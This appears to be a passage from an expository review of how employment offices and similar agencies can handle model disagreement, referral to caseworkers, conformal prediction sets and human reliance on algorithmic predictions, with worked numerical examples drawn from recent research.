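Self-consistency depends on how close the predicted probabilities are to the cutoff, as well as on epistemic uncertainty. If half of the models give a warehouse worker 0.49 and the other half 0.51, their yes-or-no predictions split evenly at a cutoff of 0.5, although the probabilities are almost the same. If half give the baker 0.1 and half 0.9, the split is the same but the probabilities are far apart. An office should therefore compare the probabilities as well. The warehouse worker's result is still arbitrary, but more data would do little to settle it.

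Cooper and colleagues also built an ensemble that declines to predict when self-consistency falls below 0.75. On an American census dataset, its error rate was 8% for the cases it decided, compared with 17% for single models on all cases. It would have been wrong in close to 40% of the cases it declined.

In the German records, the choice of model also affected who would get help. *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023) compared the models' lists of the 10% of spells with the highest scores. Overlap was the number of spells on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The two most similar models, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, had an overlap of 65%. Each list had 8,971 spells, about 1,900 of which were missing from the other. To support everyone on at least one of the two lists, an office would need about 10,900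 places instead of about 9,000.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports a less severe problem in data on more than 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons. Many models were about equally accurate, and their predictions for individuals agreed substantially more than in the theoretical worst case. The models were simple scoring rules with whole-number weights, and progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. These constraints may have made their predictions vary less than those of random forests. Singh and Castillo propose resolving the remaining disagreement by giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models predicts. This favours the prisoner, but the authorities might miss more people who reoffend.

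Disagreement between models affects people only if it changes decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether it did so for 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different historical data, and the models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. Showing officers a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

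The admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters, and the university used no cutoffs. If an employment office automatically gave places to the top 10%, every disagreement over who ranked in that group would directly affect job seekers. The admissions result also suggests a limit to what scores can achieve, because officers who respond little to an arbitrary difference in scores may respond just as little to a meaningful one.

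### Withholding predictions that contradict the evidence

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) proposes a Bayesian classifier that makes no prediction when both yes and no would contradict the data. It groups people with identical recorded features and requires the same prediction for everyone in a group. It then checks whether that prediction could plausibly be the result in another sample of the same size.

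For the 6 former business owners, there is about a 5% chance that none of another 6 would stay unemployed, and the same chance that all of them would. The method uses very strict significance levels, so it can still predict either outcome for this group. For the 100 warehouse workers, the chance that none or all of another 100 would stay unemployed is practically zero. The method therefore makes predictions for the business owners but not for the warehouse workers. To choose predictions for small groups, it requires the total number of yes predictions to also be plausible in every broader group, such as all women or all women over 50.

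O'Neill and Costello defend this choice as fairer, because a model that declined to make a prediction whenever it had little data would decline most often for minorities. In the census dataset, 37% of non-white people belonged to groups of 25 or fewer with identical features, compared with 9% of white people. But the method then makes predictions for people like the baker, about whom epistemic uncertainty is greatest.

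The test for large groups is also stricter than an employment office needs. Suppose 1,000 job seekers have identical records and 128 of them stay unemployed. Predicting either "no" or "yes" for everyone contradicts the data, so the method would decline to predict. Yet the office could use the precise estimate of 13% to rank this group below others. On the census data, the method declined for 50.4% of people.

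For broader groups, the test can be very loose. In one group of 103 women, 34 had high incomes. The method accepted any predicted total from 2 to 67, and it predicted 10. O'Neill and Costello allowed such wide ranges because no set of predictions could satisfy narrower ones for every group at once.

On COMPAS, the method made no prediction for 9.6% of defendants and was right about 77.6% of the rest, while three other models reached 67% to 69% on the same people. However, O'Neill and Costello tested their method on the same data it had learned from, and left a test on new people for later work. They argue that it cannot overfit in the usual sense, because it treats small groups as uncertain. But if a group contains only one defendant, and that defendant reoffended, the method correctly predicts "yes" for them unless the broader groups prevent it. This doesn't show that it would be right about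 the next person with the same record. COMPAS has 5,388 defendants in 1,485 groups, or fewer than four per group on average, so this could explain much of the method's advantage over the other models.

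## Letting the model decline and refer a case

A model that declines a case passes it to a caseworker, whose time is limited and who can also be wrong. The reject option is worth using only when the mistake it is likely to prevent outweighs the caseworker's time and the risk of a new error.

### When a referral is cheaper than a likely error

Let p be the probability that a job seeker will still be unemployed after 12 months. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1 and a correct one costs nothing. A referral costs d, which includes the caseworker's time and the mistakes caseworkers make. The office has three choices:

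| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Predict a short spell | p |
| Predict a long spell | 1 − p |
| Refer to a caseworker | d |

Referral is the cheapest choice when both of the other costs exceed d:

refer if min(p, 1 − p) > d

Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analysed it in 1970. The smaller of p and 1 − p is at most 0.5, so an office with a d of 0.5 or more would refer nobody.

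Suppose d = 0.2. The accountant in the previous section had a 0.16 chance of long-term unemployment, which is below d, so the model should predict a short spell. The stage designer had a 0.26 chance, which is above d, so a caseworker should look at the case. Therefore, d is also the highest chance of error that the office accepts without involving a caseworker.

Missing someone who needs help usually costs more than giving someone an unnecessary place. Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008), in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, give a version of the rule for unequal costs. Let c₊ be the cost of missing someone who stays unemployed, and c₋ the cost of an unnecessary place. Predicting a short spell then has an expected cost of p × c₊, and predicting a long one has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c₋. The office should refer when:

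d/c₊ < p < 1 − d/c₋

With c₊ = 4, c₋ = 1 and d = 0.2, the office refers everyone whose predicted probability is between 0.05 and 0.80. That includes the accountant, because predicting a short spell would now have an expected loss of 0.16 × 4 = 0.64, which is more than the 0.2 for referring the case. This range could easily include most of the office's clients.

The loss from a referral can vary too, since a delay does more damage to someone who needs help. If the loss is 0.4 for people who will stay unemployed and 0.2 for everyone else, the upper limit falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Someone with a 0.70 probability of staying unemployed then gets a place immediately, because the expected loss is higher from waiting for a caseworker (0.34) than from giving a place that may be wasted (0.30).

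Many offices would struggle to put a number on d. They could instead limit the share of cases they refer, as a ranking method in Ferrara's thesis does.

Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, but in practice a model estimates them from data. Grandvalet and colleagues observe that the estimates need to be accurate only near the cutoffs. At d = 0.2, confusing a client's probability of 0.15 with 0.25 changes the decision, while confusing 0.01 with 0.03 does not. The office should therefore check whether about 20% of the people with scores near 0.2 stay unemployed.

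### Confident predictions about unfamiliar people

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to decline a case. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot reliably predict the outcome, often because similar people have had different outcomes. In novelty rejection, the person is too different from anyone in the training data. Chow's rule works for ambiguous cases, but it can easily miss unfamiliar ones.

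Suppose a logistic regression predicts long-term unemployment from the number of years since a client last claimed unemployment benefit:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.5 − 0.1 × years

Nearly all past clients had claimed within the last 10 years. The model gives a probability of 38% to someone who claimed this year and 18% to someone who claimed 10 years ago. The woman who ran a bakery for 25 years made no claims in that time, so her probability is 4.7%. Even with the wider limits of 5% and 80%, the office would neither offer her support nor refer her case. But the 4.7% comes from extending the model's trend to 25 years, and the records contain almost nobody with a gap that long to check it against.

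Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that distance from the decision boundary is a reasonable measure of confidence only where there are many training cases. Where there are few, the developer's choice of model may entirely determine where the boundary falls.

The office therefore needs a second test, one that measures how similar a client is to past clients. Logistic regression cannot provide this, because it learns how outcomes depend on the features but not how common those features are. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one option, which is to measure the distance to a client's nearest neighbours in the training data. The office could calculate each client's distance to the 50th most similar past client, and refer anyone whose distance is greater than that of 99% of past clients. It would refer a case if either this test or Chow's rule called for it.

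Telling the caseworker which test led to the referral would help them decide what to ask. They might ask about something the records leave out, such as a driving licence, if the case is ambiguous, but they would need to ask the baker about her whole working life.

The second test may miss an unusual client if the file leaves out what makes them unusual. It might also lead the office to refer more members of small minorities, which was O'Neill and Costello's objection to declining cases for lack of data.

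### Higher average accuracy, wider gaps

A model usually becomes more accurate on average when it declines the cases it is least confident about. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested whether every group benefits, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models were known to rely on misleading patterns.

In one dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs from a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube or other device, and these are the patients who may still need a diagnosis and treatment.

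Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the models declined more cases. The results for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy when the model decided every case, were much less encouraging:

- In photographs of faces, where the task was to identify hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell.
- In the X-rays, bird photographs and online comments, it rose at some cutoffs and fell at others.
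- In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose more slowly than in other groups. When the model decided only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

On MultiNLI, the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20, even though both improved. The error rate fell by more than three quarters in the better group and by less than a third in the worst.

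Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence in a prediction, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. With a confidence cutoff of τ, the model declines every case with a margin M between −τ and τ. Its accuracy on the remaining cases is:

Pr(M ≥ τ) / [Pr(M ≥ τ) + Pr(M ≤ −τ)]

Declining cases therefore removes uncertain errors but leaves confident ones. Suppose there are 100 people in each of two groups:

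| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 70 | 20 |
| Unsure and right | 15 | 25 |
| Unsure and wrong | 10 | 25 |
| Confident and wrong | 5 | 30 |
| Accuracy if the model decides every case | 85% | 45% |
| Accuracy if it declines the unsure cases | 93% | 40% |

Overall accuracy rises from 65% to 72%, but group B's accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues proved that when margins have a symmetric distribution of a common type, such as a bell curve, declining more cases raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

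A group that starts above 50% accuracy can still fall further behind. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that made as many correct decisions and as many incorrect ones, but declined cases without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse for the group with the lowest accuracy.

They also proved a condition that a model must meet to do at least as well as this imaginary one at every cutoff. If the error rate is 20% in the worst group and 5% among everyone else, for example, the first cases the model declines must include at least four times as large a share of the worst group as of everyone else. So an office could prevent one kind of inequality only by referring members of that group much more often.

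Their remedy is to make accuracy more equal before the model declines anything. Instead of minimising the average loss over all cases, Jones and colleagues used a method called group distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

max over g of E[L | G = g]

The accuracy of models trained this way varied much less across groups. When they declined cases, the worst group's accuracy rose consistently and at about the same rate as with the imaginary model. Small gaps remained for the bird photographs and the X-rays.

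This method requires a group label for every training case, though not for new cases. Many agencies do not record ethnicity. The groups in these experiments also depended on the misleading feature, so for the X-rays, someone had to realise that tubes were a problem and record which patients had them.

These five datasets show that declining cases can widen gaps between groups, but not how often this happens. Kaiser and colleagues found that, among German job seekers, the models' accuracy became more similar across groups as they referred more cases, although accuracy did not reliably indicate who got help.

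### Who gets referred more often

Jones and colleagues concentrated on accuracy and left the fairness of unequal referral rates to later work. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, examined those rates in models that classify images by comparing them with written descriptions. They showed that a model with a single confidence cutoff decides the same share of each group's cases, wherever the cutoff is set, only if its confidence is statistically independent of group membership.

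On the bird photographs, they set the confidence cutoff so that the models would decide about 80% of cases. They measured confidence as the difference between the scores of the two most likely answers. In the group where the models decided the smallest share of cases, that share was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share, depending on the model. Using only the score of the most likely answer reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate on decided cases by about 2 points.

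On a second set of photographs, the same change had mixed effects on the gap and raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points. So even if a confidence score performed evenly across groups elsewhere, an office cannot assume it will do so with its own clients.

Sahoo and colleagues also used chance as a baseline. An office could equalise referral rates by referring people at random, but it would then refer many easy cases and decide many hard ones. A new confidence score is therefore an improvement only if it does better than mixing random noise into the old one. On the second set of photographs, the new score did not do better for one of the three models.

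Referral rates are sometimes similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how pupils will answer maths questions, using a cutoff at which the models declined about 20% of cases. They declined 19–22% of cases in every gender category, but 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper attributes the higher rates in later years to harder questions. That explanation is plausible, but an office that found a similar difference between groups of job seekers would still have to ask whether the people it referred more often were worse off as a result.

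### Why the model declines the wrong cases

A model that is right 80% of the time could in theory decide 80% of cases without a single error, by declining exactly the ones it would get wrong. If it had to decide 90% of cases, its best possible accuracy would be 0.8/0.9 = 89%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with this ideal and trace the shortfall to five sources:

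- The features do not determine the outcome, so some errors are unavoidable.
- The model is too simple to learn the real pattern.
- The confidence scores put cases in the wrong order.
- The developer has too few cases to set the cutoff and measure accuracy precisely.
- Training was imperfect, or the population has changed.

For job seekers, unavoidable errors probably account for much of the shortfall, since even good models explain little of the variation in how long people stay unemployed. Better confidence scores alone are therefore unlikely to bring an office close to the ideal.

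Developers often try to improve those scores by recalibrating them. Rabanser and Papernot found that this usually does little to reduce the shortfall, because most recalibration methods change the scores but rarely their order. Suppose a model's confidence scores for three clients are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, and recalibration changes them to 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60. An office that refers the third of its clients with the lowest scores would still refer the same person. An office that uses Chow's rule with d = 0.2 refers anyone below 0.80, so it would now refer two people instead of one. Calibration is therefore much more important for an office that uses Chow's rule than for one that refers a fixed share. To improve the order, a developer could combine several different models or estimate confidence from more of the information about each case.

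### Referring to a particular caseworker

Chow's rule uses the same d for everyone, but caseworkers have different strengths. In learning to defer, a developer trains a system either to make a prediction or to pass the case to a human expert, depending on which is likely to do better. If e(x) is the chance that a particular caseworker will misjudge client x, and t is the cost of the caseworker's time, the office should refer when:

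e(x) + t < min(p, 1 − p)

Suppose t is 0.05. One caseworker knows the theatre industry and misjudges 10% of clients like the stage designer, while another misjudges 30%. The expected loss from referring the designer is 0.15 with the first caseworker and 0.35 with the second, compared with 0.26 for relying on the model. The office should refer the designer only if the first caseworker is available.

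The developer needs a record of each caseworker's past decisions and the true outcomes, and there may not be many such cases. If the theatre specialist misjudged 4 of 40 similar clients, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 24%. At the upper end, referring the client would be a worse choice than relying on the model. The estimates also become outdated when staff leave or change jobs.

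The caseworker best suited to a case may have no time for it. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) therefore limits how many cases each expert receives in a given period. The limit is tied to a period because a caseworker who can handle 100 cases a month cannot handle all 100 in one day.

### When the office can review only half

Suppose the model refers 200 job seekers and caseworkers have time for only 100. Half of the 200 have a 0.4 chance of long-term unemployment and half have a 0.3 chance, so about 70 of them will need help. Assume that caseworkers recognise 80% of those who need help and never give anyone an unnecessary place. The results depend on what the office does with the people it cannot review:

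| Policy | People who need help but get none | Unnecessary places |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 200 (not possible here) | 14 | 0 |
| Review a random 100, no support for the rest | 42 | 0 |
| Review the 100 at 0.4, no support for the rest | 38 | 0 |
| Review the 100 at 0.4, support everyone else | 8 | 70 |

Reviewing the most uncertain cases first has the same effect as raising d from 0.2 to 0.35, which helps only slightly here. The default for the other 100 people matters much more. If missing someone is four times as bad as giving an unnecessary place, supporting them all is the better default, because it avoids 30 misses, a harm of 120, and creates 70 unnecessary places, a harm of 70. An office with too few places could not do this.

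Many offices would let people wait. If the model refers 200 people every month and caseworkers review 100, 600 people will be waiting after six months. Someone who joins the queue then will wait six months, which for a job seeker is half of the 12 months of unemployment the office was trying to prevent.

*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies referral in content moderation, where posts wait for human reviewers. It proposes weighing the expected loss from relying on the model against the congestion caused by adding another case to the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) similarly treats the burden of a referral as changing with the state of the system.

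Suppose each month of waiting adds 0.05 to the employment office's d of 0.2. With a two-month queue, d is 0.3, and the office would no longer refer the stage designer to a caseworker. This shortens the queue, but the office would have referred an identical designer who registered when the queue was empty. It would be treating similar people differently because of when they registered.

A shortage of reviewers can also affect groups unequally. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models are often more uncertain about under-represented groups. If the model refers 10% of Germans and 30% of non-Germans, and caseworkers review only half of the referred cases in each group, 5% of Germans and 15% of non-Germans are left waiting. An audit of the model's accuracy on the cases it decided would not include these people.

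### Pretending to be uncertain

An institution might refer some people's cases in order to delay them. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender labels their cases uncertain and sends them through a long review with demanding requirements until many give up, so regulators see few refusals.

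The researchers showed that a lender could build this into its model. They trained a model normally, then trained it further to be less confident about a chosen group while still giving the correct answer the highest probability. For a yes-or-no prediction, the new target for the correct answer was:

ε + (1 − ε)/2

With ε = 0.2, this is 0.6. A lender that refers everyone below 0.8 would refer almost the whole group, even though the model is usually right.

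In one experiment with loan data, the chosen group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after it, and its accuracy within the group went from 93.6% to 93.7%, so an audit of accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

A calibration audit could reveal the change, because the model would be right much more often than its stated confidence implied. In the loan experiment, the average calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, and it was 0.11 at the confidence level the researchers had targeted. The researchers also developed a cryptographic method that lets an auditor verify the calculation without seeing the model. It took about 0.4 seconds per applicant, but more than five minutes per image for a large image model.

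The auditor's data must include enough people from the affected group, and detection became less reliable as the researchers removed these people from the data. Poor calibration can also result from an honest mistake, so it is a reason to investigate and not proof of discrimination.

These experiments show that the deception is possible but don't show that any lender has used it. A lender could also get a similar result with a perfectly calibrated model by leaving some referred applications unread. To detect that, an auditor would have to follow referred applicants and compare how long each group waited, how many withdrew and how many eventually got a loan.

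## Showing uncertainty to the person who decides

When an office refers the stage designer to a caseworker, it also has to decide what to show on the caseworker's screen. It could show the model's prediction, several possible answers, a warning that the model is uncertain, or nothing from the model. Experiments with clinicians and members of the public suggest that this choice changes people's decisions and can help some groups more than others.

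### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into a prediction set, a list of possible answers that gets longer when the model is less certain. Suppose an office predicts whether each client will be unemployed for less than 6 months, 6 to 12 months, or 12 months or more. It wants the set to contain the true answer for at least 80% of clients, so it accepts an error rate α of 0.2. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the standard procedure in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

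First, the office takes some past clients whose records it did not use to train the model, and gives each a score:

score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the true answer

A high score means that the model gave the true answer a low probability. Suppose nine past clients have these scores, in order:

0.20, 0.28, 0.31, 0.40, 0.45, 0.51, 0.66, 0.80, 0.90

Next, the office finds the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of past clients. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.80. For each new client, the office then lists every answer that would have a score of 0.80 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. The accountant and the stage designer from the earlier example would get these sets:

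| | Accountant | Stage designer |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 15% | 49% |
| 6 to 12 months | 69% | 25% |
| 12 months or more | 16% | 26% |
| Prediction set | 6 to 12 months | All three answers |

The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If a new client resembles the nine past ones, the new client's score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions among all ten scores. In eight of those positions, it is no higher than the eighth of the nine past scores, so the set contains the true answer. If C(X) is the set for a person with features X, and Y is the true answer, the guarantee is:

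Pr(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even for a bad model, because a bad model produces high scores and therefore large sets. Coverage also has an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), as Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues (2025) note in *FedCF*. With 999 past clients and no tied scores, coverage is therefore between 80% and 80.1%.

### Limits of the guarantee

The past clients and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that their order of arrival carries no information. A recession would break this condition. If more people stay unemployed for over 12 months and the model still gives that answer a low probability, the sets will contain the true answer less than 80% of the time. The office would notice late, since it takes a year to learn whether a spell has lasted 12 months. Some newer methods give more weight to relevant past cases, or adjust the cutoff when recent sets have missed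 the true answer too often.

Only the cases used for calibration have to resemble the new clients. The office could therefore take a model trained in another country and calibrate it on its own clients, although the sets might be too large to be useful.

The 80% is also an average over possible groups of past clients. Depending on which nine the office picked, the true coverage of its sets could easily be anywhere from 52% to 97%. With 1,000 past clients, the range narrows to about 77.5% to 82.5%.

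The guarantee is an average over people. If coverage is 84% for the nine tenths of clients who have ordinary careers and 44% for everyone else, the average is still 80%. Hullman and colleagues found that applied papers sometimes mistakenly describe prediction sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual without assumptions about the data. The office therefore cannot tell the self-employed baker that her own set has an 80% chance of being right.

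A set can also leave out a serious risk. The accountant's set omits "12 months or more", although the model gives that answer a 16% chance. That was high enough for a referral under the unequal costs in the previous section, but the conformal procedure does not take costs into account.

A prediction set doesn't show the caseworker which of its answers is most likely, and Hullman and colleagues point out that there is no single correct way to choose an answer from the set. Sets suit people who want to limit the harm in the worst case, but a caseworker with few places to offer may have to accept some risk. A well-calibrated probability is easier to combine with a judgment of how bad each possible mistake would be.

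Sets are more useful when there are many possible answers, such as a long list of diagnoses. If the office only wanted to know whether someone would become long-term unemployed, the caseworker would learn little more from a set containing both "yes" and "no" than from a referral.

### Do prediction sets help people decide?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets, which averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers depending on the task. The two kinds of list contained the true answer about equally often, but participants with conformal sets were more accurate in all three tasks. Apparently, they could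 use the size of a set to judge how far to trust it. The tasks required only fluent English, so participants had little of the specialist knowledge a caseworker or doctor would bring.

The trial also produced a worrying result. Accuracy did not improve equally for all kinds of case, and for some it fell.

### Equal coverage and unequal help

An office that finds lower coverage for one group can calibrate each group separately. It scores past clients from each group, finds a cutoff for each group, and applies that cutoff to the group's new clients. Romano and colleagues proposed equal coverage as a standard of fairness in 2020, and many researchers adopted it.

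Suppose the eighth of nine scores is 0.70 for Germans and 0.88 for non-Germans, because the model predicts less well for non-Germans. The office lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.30 for a German and at least 0.12 for a non-German. If two accountants, one German and one non-German, both have the probabilities in the table above, the German's set contains only "6 to 12 months" and the non-German's contains all three answers. Coverage is now equal for the two groups, but the non-German's caseworker learns much less from the set.

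In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether such differences affect people's decisions. They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks. In the first task, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. In the second, they read a short biography and chose the person's occupation from 10 options. In the third, they listened to an actor and chose which of eight emotions the actor was expressing.

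Each participant completed 20 practice trials and then 50 that counted. A quarter of the participants in each task had no help. The others saw sets with a target coverage of 90%, produced by ordinary calibration, by separate calibration for each group, or by a third method that aims for a chosen average set size.

The researchers measured how much the sets helped with an odds ratio. If p₀ is the probability of a correct answer without sets and p₁ is the probability with them, then:

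odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

With separate calibration, the odds ratio was 1.37 for photographs of younger people and 0.91 for photographs of older people, where a value above 1 means that the sets helped. If participants without sets were right 60% of the time for both groups, participants with sets would be right 67% of the time for younger people and 58% for older people.

Dividing the largest odds ratio by the smallest gives a ratio of odds ratios, here 1.37/0.91 = 1.51. A value of 1 would mean that the sets helped equally with every group. The table also gives the gap in average set size between groups, measured in answers:

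| Task | Groups | Ratio, ordinary calibration | Ratio, separate calibration | Size gap, ordinary | Size gap, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | Four age categories | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 3.16 |
| Occupation from a biography | Women and men | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Emotion from a voice | Women and men | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Separate calibration made the benefits less equal in every task. Raising coverage for a group that was difficult for the model required adding answers to that group's sets, which made the sets less helpful. The groups consist of the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants, just as an office would compare groups of job seekers rather than caseworkers.

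Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalising the size of sets instead of their coverage. However, one of their results suggests that equal size is not enough. For biographies, the third method gave women and men sets whose average sizes differed by only 0.01 answers, yet the ratio was 1.34, slightly higher than with separate calibration.

The study also had too little data to measure some of these effects precisely. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed older people, so the 50 participants who saw a given kind of set together gave roughly 160 answers about them. The odds ratio of 0.91 for older people did not differ significantly from 1, so the study does not establish that the sets made those decisions worse. Dividing the largest value by the smallest also exaggerates inequality when the estimates are noisy, because the result can never be less than 1. But that problem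 affects both kinds of calibration, and the results went in the same direction in all three tasks.

Caseworkers may not behave like these participants, because they have more than a second to look at a case and can ask questions. The accuracy measure also counted every mistake equally.

Equal set size has a drawback too, because it can leave one group with lower coverage. In the photograph task, ordinary calibration left a coverage gap of 11 percentage points between age groups. Participants with conformal sets chose an answer from the set 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and group. If caseworkers did the same, they would seldom find the true answer when the set left it out, and sets would leave it out more often for the group with lower coverage.

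An office could limit the coverage gap instead of removing it, as Srinivasan and colleagues do. If one organisation holds all the data, their method needs at least 2/c past cases for each combination of group and relevant answer, where c is the largest gap allowed. For a limit of 5 percentage points, that is at least 40 cases for each combination, which even a small office might have.

### Language models in place of reviewers

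Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the participants with language models in *Beyond Procedure*. They repeated the three tasks and added a fourth, in which a model estimated people's incomes from American census records. In one experiment they collected 60,000 answers for less than a dollar, while the study with 600 people had cost about £1,500 in payments for 30,000.

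The language models reproduced the main pattern. This table gives the ratio of odds ratios for ordinary and then separate calibration:

| Task | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | 1.26, 1.51 | 1.09, 1.38 |
| Occupation from a biography | 1.12, 1.33 | 1.07, 1.08 |
| Emotion from a voice | 1.01, 1.28 | 1.11, 1.79 |

Liu and colleagues then compared five ways of making the sets. In all four tasks, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with more equal set sizes, and less equal under methods with more equal coverage. Each trend came from only five methods, so it shows a consistent direction more than a precise relationship.

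They favour calibration by clusters of labels. This method finds a cutoff for each cluster of answers that are about equally difficult for the model, rather than for each group of people. An employment office might have one cutoff for "12 months or more" and another for the two shorter answers, and would apply both to everyone. The German and non-German accountants would then get the same set.

Liu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gap in average set size between groups. Part of this limit comes from differences in set size between answers in the same cluster, which shrink as the number of clusters grows. Another part comes from differences between clusters, which tend to grow with more clusters because each cutoff then depends on fewer past cases. For biographies and voices, two clusters gave the smallest gap.

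This method had mixed results. Compared with ordinary calibration, it reduced the ratio from 1.07 to 1.02 for biographies and from 1.19 to 1.07 for incomes, but raised it from 1.09 to 1.14 for photographs and hardly changed it for voices. An office would have to test the method on its own cases.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because Liu and colleagues adjusted their analysis to match the human results. Language models chose answers from the sets very often, so the researchers added that tendency to their statistical model. Without this adjustment, the order for biographies reversed, with a ratio of 1.27 for ordinary calibration and 1.10 for separate calibration. The adjustment also removes information an office would want, because the sets can make decisions unequal if reviewers follow them more closely for one group than for another.

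The language model used to identify emotions in voices was also an odd substitute for a person. Without a set, it was right only 21% of the time. When it chose an answer outside a set, it was never right, and 42% of those answers were not among the eight emotions. More capable models might not solve the problem, since they relied on the sets even more in early experiments.

Language models do not tire or learn during the experiment, which Liu and colleagues count as an advantage, but this is a serious limitation for a study of caseworkers. A caseworker may have forty files to finish by Friday, may have seen the office's model make a mistake last week, and may have to explain a decision to a supervisor. The researchers propose using language models to decide which methods to test on people, not to replace human trials. An office could reasonably drop a method that fails badly in a test with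 language models, but it should not adopt one only because it passes.

### Relying too much or too little on a model

Many agencies treat a human reviewer as protection against a model's mistakes. This works only if the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations and accepts right ones. Research summarised in *Unequal Uncertainty* found that people often do neither reliably. They accept wrong recommendations, a tendency called automation bias, and an explanation can make them more likely to accept a recommendation, right or wrong. They also ignore good recommendations, partly because they find it hard to judge the model's accuracy or their own.

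Evidence from real decisions is mixed on how much people rely on a model's score. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the hospital model that predicted costs, while the university admissions officers hardly responded to a more favourable score.

Reviewers who overrule a model do not necessarily improve the decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reported in 2023 that most overrides were no better than random, although a small minority of decision-makers did better than the algorithm. *Unequal Uncertainty* presents their study as evidence about lenders, but the decision-makers were bail judges. A lender or an employment office would have to check whether its own staff's overrides help.

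In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools. An agency might adopt a model with a high error rate because a caseworker makes the final decision, even though nobody has shown that caseworkers can spot the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the caseworker. Green would require agencies to show, before they use a tool, that it is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works.

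His argument does not mean removing the reviewer would make people safer. In Michigan, a reviewer who looked for evidence of fraud could have stopped many of the automatic findings. But a reviewer needs enough time to do this, and the agency needs to measure what difference the review makes.

### What happens when the model says nothing

One way to prevent automation bias is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Simulations of this approach usually assume that, when a prediction is hidden, people decide exactly as they would without a model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians.

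Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of the three, and each condition needed its own treatment. The clinicians decided the first three cases alone. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see all of a model's predictions or only some. When the system withheld a prediction, the screen showed a message that the model "defers to you".

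For the predictions that the system was designed to withhold, nearly all of which were wrong, the results were:

| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment when the patient did not have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment when the patient had the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

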